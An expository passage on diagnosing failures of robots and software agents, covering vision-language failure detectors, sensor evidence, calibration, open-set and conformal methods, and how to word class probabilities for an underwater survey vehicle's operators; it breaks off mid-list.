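The kitchen model received exact positions and distances from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate them, largely from camera images, so recent systems usually start from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Such a model has already trained on vast amounts of material from the web. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of robot failures.

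The papers report two abilities that are easy to confuse, detection, which is deciding whether an attempt failed, and identification, which is choosing the type or cause of the failure.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect failures. They assembled more than 36,000 examples, about half of them successes, and made the failures by altering successful attempts. For plans, they used five types of failure: a wrong object, a wrong placement or state, steps in the wrong order, a missing step, and steps that contradict each other. For movements in a simulator, they used four: a gripper that doesn't close, an imprecise grasp or push, a wrong object, and a wrong placement or state. For recordings of real robots, they mostly kept the images and changed the instruction, so a robot that had correctly put a cup on a plate would appear to have failed at a different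 task.

Guardian's final answer is only "success" or "failure". On three sets of real-robot data that it had not trained on, it judged 77 to 86 per cent of movements correctly. Two of those sets also include plans, of which it judged 70 and 89 per cent correctly. Sorting the failures by type still shows which ones it misses. Across four of the test sets, it caught 96 per cent of the movements that made no progress but only 61 per cent of those that left the right object in the wrong place or state. Its errors usually came from misdescribing the images, and less often from reasoning badly from a correct description.

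Pacaud and colleagues measured how well training on simulated failures carries over to real robots. Fine-tuning on simulated failures alone raised accuracy on simulated tests from 65 to 82 per cent, but lowered it on one of the real-robot sets from 75 to 66 per cent. Training on simulated and real recordings together raised accuracy on that real-robot set to 85 per cent.

For identification, the best results come from Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*. They recorded 5,202 attempts by a real two-armed robot at 100 tasks, most of them under human remote control, and turned the recordings into 58,128 questions and answers. Annotators sorted the failures into four types:

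- an error in the task plan;
- a gripper in the wrong position or orientation;
- a gripper that opens or closes wrongly;
- interference by a person.

The fine-tuned model ViFailback-8B correctly distinguished failure from success in 98.2 per cent of test cases and identified the type of failure in 90.8 per cent. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 93.4 per cent on detection but only 40.9 per cent on type.

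GPT-4o's detection score is less impressive than it looks, because 87 per cent of the recorded attempts are failures and a program that always answered "failed" would be right that often. ViFailback-8B's score of 90.8 per cent on failure type is much harder to get by guessing. But its training data covered 95 of the 100 tasks, so it included at least 17 of the 22 tasks in the test, as well as the same robot. The score shows that a model can learn to identify failure types from real video of one robot, but not how well it would do with a different robot.

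*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) used synthetic video of failures. The researchers took recordings of successful attempts, altered the robot's commands, and had a generative model produce video of what would have followed. Automatic checks removed 42 per cent of the results as implausible or unsuitable, leaving more than 120,000. The four types of failure are a gripper that is in the wrong place, closes too late, closes too weakly or doesn't close at all. The researchers chose them partly because the video generator could produce them reliably.

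Their model also proposes a correction, such as moving the gripper two steps to the left before grasping. The score for corrections gives partial credit for the failure type, the stage of the task, and either the direction and size of the change or its timing. The model scored 81.3 per cent on synthetic video and 47.2 per cent on 100 recordings of a real robot. Gemini-3-Flash, without fine-tuning, detected success or failure in 98 per cent of the same real recordings, compared with 82 per cent for the fine-tuned model. However, it scored only 37.4 per cent on corrections.

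| Work | Training data | Detection | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacaud and colleagues | Altered successes, simulated and real | 77–86% for movements, 70–89% for plans | Not scored |
| Zeng and colleagues | 4,702 real attempts | 98% | 91% for four types |
| Li and colleagues | Over 120,000 synthetic videos | 95% on synthetic video, 82% on real | Scored only as part of the correction: 81% on synthetic video, 47% on real |

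The tests differ too much for a ranking, but the general models can often detect that a robot has failed without being able to identify what went wrong. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations are right.

### What the sensors can reveal

Better training can't help a model identify a cause that left no trace in the data. Video doesn't record forces, so *ProTracer* (2026) adds readings of the robot's own state, which software converts into text for an existing vision-language model. The system also looks for the moment when an attempt first went wrong.

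In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) measured what each sensor contributes. In their simulation, a robot turns a key with one hand and pushes the door with the other. The door opens only if the robot pushes hard enough while the key is turned, and the force required varies between attempts. The simulator records the state of the lock, so the researchers could read the cause of each failure from that record instead of relying on someone to judge it from video.

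A simple classifier was trained on one sensor at a time and scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 at recognising that the key had slipped out of the lock when it used the torque sensor in the wrist of the hand holding the key, and 0.52 when it used the other hand's force sensor. To tell which hand had been late, a classifier needed information about both arms, but the positions and velocities of their joints were enough.

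Some attempts failed both because one hand was late and because the push was too weak. When the hand with the key was late, the push ended before the key turned, so nothing the robot felt could show whether the force would have been enough. No sensor did appreciably better than chance at distinguishing these failures from ones where only the timing was wrong, and more training data would not change that.

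Of 386 failures in which the robot had made the right movements but the door stayed shut, a system that always named a single cause fixed 211 within two further tries. Another system checked only whether the two hands had acted at the same time, corrected timing or force accordingly, and corrected both if that failed. It fixed 297, as many as a system that was given the true cause. For an operator, the equivalent would be an explanation that lists both possible causes in the order to check them.

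Bonin and colleagues also asked the original version of Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that Zeng and colleagues and Li and colleagues had fine-tuned, whether the hand with the key had been late. They worded the question in three ways, and the model's scores on the same images ranged from 0.47 to 0.98. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity scored 0.99. The model had evidently extracted the information from the images, but whether its answer contained that information depended on how the question was worded.

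### Finding the failing step in a software agent's log

For software agents, the evidence is a text log that can run to hundreds of steps, and the task is to name the step where the failure began and sometimes its type. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten types, such as stopping too early, repeating steps and calling a tool incorrectly. Bi, Gao and colleagues made 303 test logs by injecting failures into successful runs. Their system, AgentScope, turns a log into a graph of steps, uses a language model to check it for each type of failure, and selects the failure that best explains the outcome. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, it found the right step in 28 to 31 per cent of logs and the right type in 42 to 46 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it found the right step in 33 to 35 per cent. The figures for type are generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right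 type was anywhere among those AgentScope had detected. Without AgentScope, when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were given only the whole log and the list of types, they found the right step in 2 to 4 per cent of logs and the right type in 18 to 21 per cent.

Newer models do better on their own than older models did with AgentScope. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on Who&When, an established benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra named the failing step in 52 per cent of the short logs (nine steps on average), and Opus 4.8 did so in 39 per cent of the long ones (29 steps on average). AgentScope's best results there, with older models, were 38 and 26 per cent. In smaller models, Zheng and colleagues found the same gap that Bonin and colleagues did: the models' internal activity contained more information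 about the failing step than their answers did.

Real logs can be far longer. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of two or three novels. Opus 4.8 tended to settle on a plausible cause before it had read much of the evidence. When the researchers repeatedly told it to challenge its answer and look at unread parts of the log, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false causes on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.61. On short logs, which it had already read in full, the same instructions made it slightly less accurate because they led it to abandon correct answers. *DeFA* (2026) instead traces how an error in one step spreads to later ones, and gains 6 to 7 percentage points in naming the exact step on 100 logs that include images or other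 media.

Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes as costly and often ambiguous. Who&When generally marks the first mistake in a log, while AgentScope selects the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome. Bi and colleagues found that many of the steps AgentScope selected with GPT-5.1 that were counted as wrong came later in the same chain of events as the marked mistake.

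## What a class probability means

An operator who reads "thruster fault, 0.60" will probably take it to mean that a thruster fault causes six out of ten failures like this one. This is true only under certain conditions, which the operator cannot check from the number alone.

### From scores to probabilities

The function that turns a classifier's scores into class probabilities is called softmax. With four causes and scores z₁ to z₄, which can be any positive or negative numbers, the probability of cause k is

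pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)]

where exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Suppose that the survey vehicle surfaces early again, and the scores are 2.48 for a thruster fault, 1.61 for a strong current, 0.69 for a position-sensor fault and 0 for an error in the plan. The exponentials are about 12, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

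Any four scores, even those of an untrained model, would give numbers that add up to 1. Training ties the numbers to real frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites a standard result that the usual logarithmic training penalty is lowest, on average, when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. So the output of a well-trained classifier is at best the conditional probability of a cause given the evidence the classifier received, provided the causes are as common as in the training data and the true cause is on the list.

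Because a class probability depends on the evidence the classifier receives, two classifiers can give the same failure different probabilities without either being wrong. One that receives the thruster's temperature and electric current might give a thruster fault 0.60. Another that receives only depth, heading and speed might give 0.45 to a thruster fault and 0.45 to a strong current, because both slow the vehicle. Each could be right about how often each cause is present when it receives that evidence. Two nearly equal probabilities may therefore mean only that the vehicle lacks a sensor that could distinguish the causes.

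### How common each cause is

Suppose the engineers trained the classifier on the same number of examples of each of the four causes, as they might if they injected the faults themselves. But at sea, strong currents cause 60 per cent of the failures and thruster faults only 10 per cent.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cause given the evidence is proportional to how common the cause is multiplied by how likely it is to produce that evidence. The classifier's output already reflects how common each cause was in the training data. Replacing that frequency with the one in the field means dividing each probability by the cause's share of the training data, multiplying by its share in the field, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The training shares here are all 0.25, so the division affects every cause equally and the table omits it.

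| Cause | Classifier's output | Share in the field | Product | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster fault | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.26 |
| Strong current | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.64 |
| Position-sensor fault | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| Error in the plan | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

A strong current is now the most probable cause. The telemetry still favours a thruster fault, but strong currents are much more common. The team doesn't need exact frequencies to reach this conclusion. The telemetry favours a thruster fault over a strong current by 0.60 to 0.25, or 2.4 to 1, so a current is more probable once currents are more than 2.4 times as common as thruster faults. In the example they are six times as common.

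*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests patient records from past years as a source of field frequencies in medicine, and dive reports could serve the same purpose for a survey vehicle. The weights will be rough, because those reports contain the operators' own judgements of the causes and a new site may have stronger currents than the old ones.

Reweighting also assumes label shift, meaning that the frequencies of the causes change but each cause still produces the same evidence as it did in training. Suppose the engineers imitated thruster faults by switching a thruster off, but at sea the faults come from weed building up slowly around the propeller. The telemetry of a thruster fault has then changed too, and no set of frequencies will correct for that. In covariate shift, by contrast, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels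 stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, treats the assumptions behind these corrections as separate hypotheses to test. It also warns against concluding that the relation between inputs and labels has changed just because one attempt at reweighting failed.

### When the cause may not be on the list

Softmax divides all the probability among the listed causes, so unlisted causes get none. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that something unlisted made the vehicle surface, such as an abandoned fishing line snagged on the hull. The four listed causes then share the remaining 70 per cent. The probability of the strong current falls from 0.64 to about 0.45, and that of the thruster fault from 0.26 to about 0.18. The current is still the most likely cause on the list, but the chance that it made the vehicle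 surface is now below one half. Whether a sentence should call 0.45 "likely" or "possible" is a separate choice.

The 30 per cent has to be the chance that this particular failure has an unlisted cause, given its telemetry. Even if unlisted causes account for 30 per cent of all failures, the chance could be much lower for a failure whose telemetry closely matches a typical strong current, or much higher for one whose telemetry matches nothing on record. The softmax output can't distinguish these cases. Raising or lowering all four scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a failure that fits every listed cause badly can get the same 0.60 as one that fits them well.

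A team can use its records to make a first estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a cause nobody has recorded before. A classical formula for this is the Good–Turing estimator, which Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build on in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. It divides the number of causes recorded exactly once by the total number of failures. If detailed notes on 40 failures include 12 causes that each occurred once, the estimate is 12/40, or 30 per cent. This works only if the team wrote down specific causes instead of fitting each failure into one of four classes, and if future failures arise in much the same conditions as past ones.

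### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between the probability given to a class and how often that class is correct. Researchers usually check it for the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the most likely class. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the predictions with confidence p are correct. For example, of 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

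Real tests have too few cases to check every value of p separately, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of cases, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the other two terms are the share of correct labels and the average confidence in that bin. The next table applies the formula to the invented test of 200 failures, in which the survey vehicle's classifier labelled 150 correctly.

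| Confidence | Failures | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The error is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.08, or about 0.05. The classifier is overconfident, especially when it assigns its highest probabilities. When it gives a cause a probability of about 0.98, it should be wrong one time in fifty, but it is wrong one time in ten.

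A classifier can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. Thruster faults caused 60 of the 200 failures, so a program that answered "thruster fault, 0.30" every time would have an error of zero but give the operator no information about each failure. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* relies mainly on other measures, such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probabilities and the actual outcome. The calibration error also depends on where the bins begin and end. It is computed only from the leading class, so it doesn't show whether the 0.25 for a strong current is reliable, though an operator might want to use that probability.

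Such a test treats labels as the correct answers, but labels can be wrong or debatable, as with Sentry's 510th dive. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) tested text and image classifiers on examples about which human labellers disagreed. The models' probabilities did not match the spread of human answers, even after calibration on single labels. Similarly, if a fault classifier is calibrated on operators' labels, a probability of 0.80 means that an operator would choose that label in about 80 per cent of such cases. The cause is actually present that often only if the operators are right.

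### Temperature scaling and its limits

Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but often overconfident. They offer the partial explanation that a network can still lower its training penalty by becoming more confident after it labels almost all its training examples correctly, and that this extra confidence is not justified on new cases.

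Temperature scaling, a remedy for poorly calibrated probabilities, divides every score by the same positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, the survey vehicle's probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. Engineers choose the T that minimises the training penalty on labelled cases kept out of training. For one large image classifier, this reduced the calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

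Engineers can apply the method even if they have only the probabilities, without the scores. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result. They also warn that with a small sample, the classifier may happen to label every held-out case correctly, which makes the best-fitting T effectively zero and pushes every confidence to 1. This could easily happen to a team with only fifteen held-out failures. A simple safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1, so that the procedure can only reduce confidence.

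Temperature scaling never changes the order of the causes, so accuracy stays the same. For the same reason, no temperature could have moved the strong current ahead of the thruster fault in the reweighting example. Correcting for field frequencies is a separate step.

The method also relies on new cases resembling the ones used to choose T. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on satellite and aerial images with 16 pretrained image models. On two of the datasets, the calibration error was about 0.02 for clear images. Under simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.25 for models pretrained on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling could not offset the increase. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Murky water or a worn sensor could similarly worsen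 the calibration of a vehicle's classifier, and the team would not notice until it had checked enough new failures by hand.

### High confidence in the wrong cause

A classifier can be very confident about a failure whose cause was absent from its training data. It learns only what separates the causes in that data from one another. If thruster faults draw more current than the other failures, the classifier may learn to raise the thruster score as the current rises. If a snagged fishing line then holds the vehicle back and the motors draw twice as much current as in any training example, the thruster score may climb beyond its usual range although no thruster is faulty.

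The exponentials amplify this effect. If the unfamiliar telemetry doubled all four scores in the survey example, the exponentials would be about 144, 25, 4 and 1, and the probability of a thruster fault would rise from 0.60 to 0.83. Tripling the scores would raise it to 0.93. Telemetry far from the training data can therefore produce a higher class probability than an ordinary thruster fault does.

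A classifier that is well calibrated on known causes can still be overconfident on unknown ones. In *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects intruders from vibrations in a buried or fence-mounted optical fibre. Its calibration error was only 0.024 on known kinds of event, but its average confidence on unknown kinds was still 0.845.

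Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, found the same problem with an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors that recognises plant diseases by smell. They left each of five diseases out of training in turn, then checked whether low confidence could identify it. Confidence scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and temperature scaling did not help. For two of the diseases, the network was more confident about the unfamiliar smell than about familiar ones.

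### Adding an "unknown" answer

In open-set diagnosis, the classifier can label a failure as matching none of its classes. Most methods measure how far the new case is from known cases instead of relying on softmax confidence.

Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, developed such a method for industrial plants, which run in several operating modes. The same fault can look quite different in each mode, so one average example per fault would be a poor reference. Their method has four steps:

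1. A neural network condenses each stretch of sensor readings into a set of features.
2. For each known state, which may be a fault or normal operation, a clustering program sorts the training examples into groups that should correspond to the operating modes.
3. For each group, the software measures how far the training examples lie from the centre, and fits a statistical curve to the largest distances.
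4. The network labels a new case as usual, but the software changes the label to "unknown" if the case lies too far from the nearest group of that class.

They tested it on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, with 13 known states and one unlisted fault at a time. The method caught 98.7 per cent of the unlisted cases and wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of the known ones. Six established methods, including a simple threshold on softmax confidence, wrongly rejected only 1 to 2 per cent of the known cases, but each accepted more than half of the unlisted ones as known. On a real heating and cooling rig with a pump blockage and a pipe blockage, the new method was right in 99.7 per cent of cases overall. One of the established methods reached 99.5 per cent on the rig but only 74 per cent on the simulated plant, so success on one machine is weak evidence of success on another.

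The test was also favourable because the new cases came from the same operating modes as the training data. Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, set a harder task, diagnosing faulty bearings at speeds and loads that differed from those in training. They report only a combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known faults and the share of unknown faults caught. It ranged from about 80 to 99 out of 100. A score of 80 could mean 80 per cent on both measures, or 100 per cent on one and 67 on the other, and the difference would matter to an operator.

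| Work | Setting | Unlisted cases caught | Known cases wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Atoui and Li | Simulated chemical plant | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Six established methods in the same test | Simulated chemical plant | Under 50% each | 1–2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Bearings at new speeds and loads | Combined score only: 80–99 | Combined score only |
| Siwek and colleagues, distance from known classes | Plant diseases by smell | 87.3% | 5% |
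| Siwek and colleagues, distance and a second test must agree | Plant diseases by smell | 66.8% | 0.8% |

The last two rows concern smells instead of faults, but they show the trade-off. With a stricter rule for answering "unknown", a classifier rejects fewer known cases but misses more unlisted ones. Zhu and colleagues found the same when they varied their threshold, which compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest classes. Their method rejected too many known faults at low values and accepted unknown ones at high values, and 0.3 worked best. But they compared these values on three of the test tasks themselves, and a team at sea has no examples of the unknown faults to tune a threshold on.

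How far to trust an "unknown" answer also depends on how rare unlisted causes are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 failures have an unlisted cause. At the rates in the first row, the software would answer "unknown" about 60 times and be right 49 times. If it caught 87.3 per cent of failures with unlisted causes and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of those with listed causes, it would answer "unknown" about 92 times and be right only 44 times.

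Measuring distance also has weaknesses. Siwek and colleagues repeated their experiment on data from gas sensors that had drifted over three years. The distance method scored 0.63 at recognising unlisted gases, slightly worse than softmax confidence and well below its own 0.97 on the plant diseases. Drift may have moved the readings for familiar gases away from their old positions, so that they looked new. With so few gases and diseases, none of the differences between the methods was statistically significant.

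Hou and colleagues instead added physical checks. A real disturbance near the fibre should affect a short stretch of it, differ from place to place, and stand out from the noise. In simulations, the checks prevented every false alarm from unfamiliar nuisances that violated these expectations. But in field recordings, the unfamiliar nuisances included watering and passing vehicles, which are physically ordinary disturbances, and all of them passed the checks. A snagged fishing line would also be a physically ordinary disturbance for a survey vehicle, so it could pass similar checks.

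An "unknown" answer leaves the cause unidentified, but the samples that receive it can be used to add a new cause to the list. Siwek and colleagues' software set aside unfamiliar samples and, once it had 20, trained a new class on them. This happened in 19 of 25 simulations, and the updated classifiers then recognised the new class 98 per cent of the time. A vehicle team might wait years to collect 20 failures of one new kind.

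### Leaving a case to a person

Abstention means giving no label and passing the case to a person. It differs from an "unknown" answer, because a classifier may abstain when two listed causes fit equally well. Classifiers usually abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. Zhou proposes this rule for self-driving cars but calls such cases "unknown".

In the invented test of 200 failures, a threshold of 0.8 would leave 100 cases labelled, 90 of them correctly. Accuracy on the labelled cases would rise from 75 to 90 per cent, but people would have to examine the other 100 cases, including 60 that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

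The right confidence threshold for abstaining depends on how long a review takes and how much time a wrong label wastes. Suppose that reviewing the logs takes three hours and reliably finds the cause, while acting on a wrong label wastes twelve hours. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 3/12, so the classifier should abstain when its confidence is below 0.75. The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well the confidence is calibrated, and the calculation leaves out how the operator will react to a stated confidence.

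Abstention cannot catch errors made with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues found that under the heaviest simulated cloud, the models' accuracy fell to 15 per cent, but nearly all of their answers still passed a confidence threshold.

### Sets of causes with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the operator a set of causes instead of a single one, and guarantees how often such sets contain the true cause. The classifier does not have to be well calibrated for the guarantee to hold. In the most practical version, engineers take a trained classifier and proceed as follows:

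1. They collect failures with known causes that they did not use for training, say 99 of them.
2. For each, they compute a score that measures how badly the classifier did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true cause.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For sets that should contain the true cause at least 90 per cent of the time, they take the score at position 0.9 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th.
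4. For a new failure, they include every cause whose score is no higher than that value.

If the 90th score is 0.80, the set contains every cause with a probability of at least 0.20. For the failure with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set is "thruster fault or strong current". When one cause has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that cause, while in a very unclear case it might contain all four. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) applies such sets to faulty bearings and uses their average size to measure uncertainty. A set of two causes is often practical because a technician can check both before the next dive.

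The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new failure comes from the same conditions as the 99 collected ones, its score for the true cause is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 scores, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. Guaranteeing 90 per cent coverage requires at least 9 collected failures, and 95 per cent requires at least 19. With fewer, the set has to include every cause.

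The 90 per cent is an average over all failures, and it need not hold for each cause. If 90 of 100 failures came from strong currents and 10 from errors in the plan, sets that always included the current and never the plan would meet the target while missing every plan error. Because the guarantee is an average, it is also sensitive to changes in how often each cause occurs. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* shows this by resampling a test set to change the class proportions, after which the sets no longer reach their promised coverage. If the team knows the new proportions, it can reweight the collected failures to match.

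The guarantee can fail badly when conditions change in less predictable ways. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of data from the COVID-19 period, aimed for 90 per cent coverage on several prediction tasks. Coverage ranged from 84 to almost 100 per cent before the shift, and from 12 to 100 per cent after it. Standard statistical tests detected a change in every task, so they could not show which sets had become useless. A method that adjusts the sets as new outcomes arrive restored the average coverage but made the sets much less informative.

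Unlisted causes also break the coverage guarantee, because an ordinary set can contain only listed ones. Xie and colleagues calculated that if 30 per cent of failures have an unlisted cause, sets designed for 90 per cent coverage will contain the true cause only 60 to 70 per cent of the time, however good the classifier is. They propose first testing whether the cause is likely to be new and, if necessary, adding a "joker" to the set that stands for every cause not yet on record. This restores the full guarantee, as long as new failures come from the same conditions as the old ones. For the survey vehicle, such a set might be "thruster fault, strong current or something not on the list".

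## Turning class probabilities into a sentence

After the correction for how common each cause is at sea, the survey vehicle's probabilities are 0.64 for a strong current, 0.26 for a thruster fault, 0.09 for a position-sensor fault and 0.02 for an error in the plan. (They sum to 1.01 because of rounding.) Software turns these numbers into a sentence in five steps, each of which discards information.

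The first step is to select the causes to mention. These may be the most probable cause alone, every cause above a threshold, or a conformal set. Mentioning only the current omits three causes that together have a 36 per cent chance of including the right one.

Next it adds evidence, usually a few readings chosen by a fixed rule or by a method that scores how much each input contributed to the output. The sentence leaves out the other readings, including any that point to a different cause. In the running example, if the sentence puts "low speed over the seabed" beside "strong current", an operator will take the low speed as evidence of a current, although it fits a weak thruster just as well. A fairer account would be that currents cause most failures at sea, but these readings look somewhat more like a thruster fault.

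The third step replaces a number with a word or a level. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat program that answers operators' questions about underwater vehicles. Its probabilities come from a decision tree that the researchers built from an expert's spoken commentary on mission videos. The program writes "high confidence" above 80 per cent, "medium" from 40 to 80 and "low" below 40. Probabilities of 41 and 79 per cent therefore get the same label, while 39 and 41 per cent get different ones.

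The fourth step is to suggest a check, typically from a table that links each cause to one or two actions. Such a table leaves out how much effort a check takes and how much the operator would learn from it. For the survey vehicle, a short thruster test is more useful than its place in the ranking suggests, because it helps distinguish between the two most likely causes. If the test is reliable and the thruster passes, the probability of a strong current rises from 0.64 to about 0.86.

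In the last step, the software writes the sentence, and the cause it names first gains some emphasis. Readers cannot reliably recover the original probabilities from the prose. Storing the four numbers with the sentence takes almost no space and lets an investigator see later what the classifier produced.

### Four wordings of the same probabilities

| Wording | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Top cause only | "The vehicle surfaced because of a strong current." |
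| Two causes with numbers | "The most probable causes are a strong current (64 per cent) and a thruster fault (26 per cent)." |
| "Probably" | "The vehicle probably surfaced because of a strong current." |
| Cause not established | "The cause of the early surfacing is not established." |

The first sentence would be the same if the current had a probability of 0.99, or of 0.30 with the other three causes slightly less likely. "Probably" signals doubt but doesn't show which other causes are likely. The remaining 36 per cent could all belong to the thruster or all to the mission plan, and the operator would respond differently in each case.

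With two causes and their probabilities, the operator can see the main alternative and work out that about 10 per cent is left for everything else. But "64 per cent" looks more exact than it is, because it depends on rough estimates of how common each cause is. If currents caused 50 per cent of failures at sea instead of 60, and thruster faults 20 per cent instead of 10, the probabilities from the same telemetry would be 46 per cent for the current and 44 per cent for the thruster.

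"Cause not established" is true, since nobody has yet inspected the vehicle, but on its own it gives the operator nothing to check first. It is most useful when an unlisted cause is a serious possibility. With a 30 per cent chance of an unlisted cause, no listed cause is more than 50 per cent likely. The sentence could then open with "cause not established" and name the current and the thruster as the first things to check.

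Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe the choice between these wordings as a trade-off between completeness (giving every plausible reason) and soundness (giving only those with high confidence). Their program favours completeness. When a user asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, the program gives two reasons, a GPS fix and a move to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. When the user asks again later in the mission, the program has more information and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

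### When the likelier cause leads to the wrong action

Suppose the operator can either send the vehicle back down to finish the survey or recover it, which means lifting it on deck and checking it. Recovery takes 1 unit, say an hour of ship time, and always prevents the loss a faulty thruster would cause. Sending the vehicle down with a faulty thruster loses 20 units.

If p is the probability of a thruster fault, sending the vehicle down costs 20 × p on average, while recovery costs 1 whatever the cause. Recovery pays when

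20 × p > 1, or p > 0.05

In the example, p is 0.26, so sending the vehicle down costs about 5 units on average, five times as much as recovering it. The sentence "The vehicle surfaced because of a strong current" correctly names the most probable cause, but an operator who reads only that would reasonably wait for the current to ease and relaunch, which is the more expensive action.

The costs are rough, and a check on deck can miss a fault. But 0.26 is far enough above the threshold of 0.05 that fairly large errors would not change the decision. Relaunching would become the better choice only if the loss from a missed thruster fault fell below about 4 units. Allowing a 30 per cent chance of an unlisted cause lowers p to about 0.18, which is still well above the threshold.

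Software that selects causes by probability alone can't make this distinction. A better rule is to mention a cause whenever its probability multiplied by the loss from ignoring it exceeds the loss from checking for it. If the loss from each check is 1 unit, the software should mention a position-sensor fault with probability 0.09 when the loss from ignoring it would be more than about 11 units, and an error in the plan with probability 0.02 when the loss from ignoring it would be more than about 50. Engineers and operators would have to agree on these losses before the mission.

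### Templates, rules and language models

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps. With four causes and three levels of confidence, a template that names one cause can produce only twelve sentences, so the team can read all of them before the vehicle goes into the water. But templates are stiff, and the engineers need a separate one for every combination of causes they want to cover.

Rule-based text generation builds the sentence from smaller parts. One rule might add a second cause if ignoring it would have serious consequences, another might put the two causes in order, and a third might join them with "or". Such rules cover many more situations than a handful of templates. They are harder to test than templates because they interact, but an engineer can trace a wrong sentence to a rule and correct it.

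A trained text generator learns its phrasing from examples. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier paper from the group that built the surrogate model for marine vehicles. It reduces each change in a vehicle's behaviour to three items: the behaviour, its cause and the time. A text-generation model then turns these items, such as "obstacle avoidance", "obstacle found" and a timestamp, into a sentence. The three items limit what the model writes about. In early simulations the sentences matched the input, though the paper gives no error rate.

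General language models write the most natural text and can adapt it to the operator's question. They can also add causes, numbers or advice that are not in the input, and the operator cannot detect these additions from the fluent text alone. One solution is to let the model write freely and then check the result with ordinary software.

### A language model that words the decision but does not make it

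In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) built and tested a system of this kind for industrial telemetry, such as tank levels or the temperature of a heated vessel. When a reading differs from its expected value, conventional detectors classify the cause as a real change in the process, a faulty instrument, corruption of the data on its way to the operator, or "undetermined".

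The language model receives the detectors' decision, the evidence behind it and a list of eight permitted checks, two for each of the four answers. It writes a short explanation and picks a check. Software then tests the reply against six rules:

1. The reply has the required format, with separate fields for the cause, the explanation and the next check.
2. The stated cause is the one the detectors chose.
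3. Every number in the explanation also occurs in the input, allowing for rounding.
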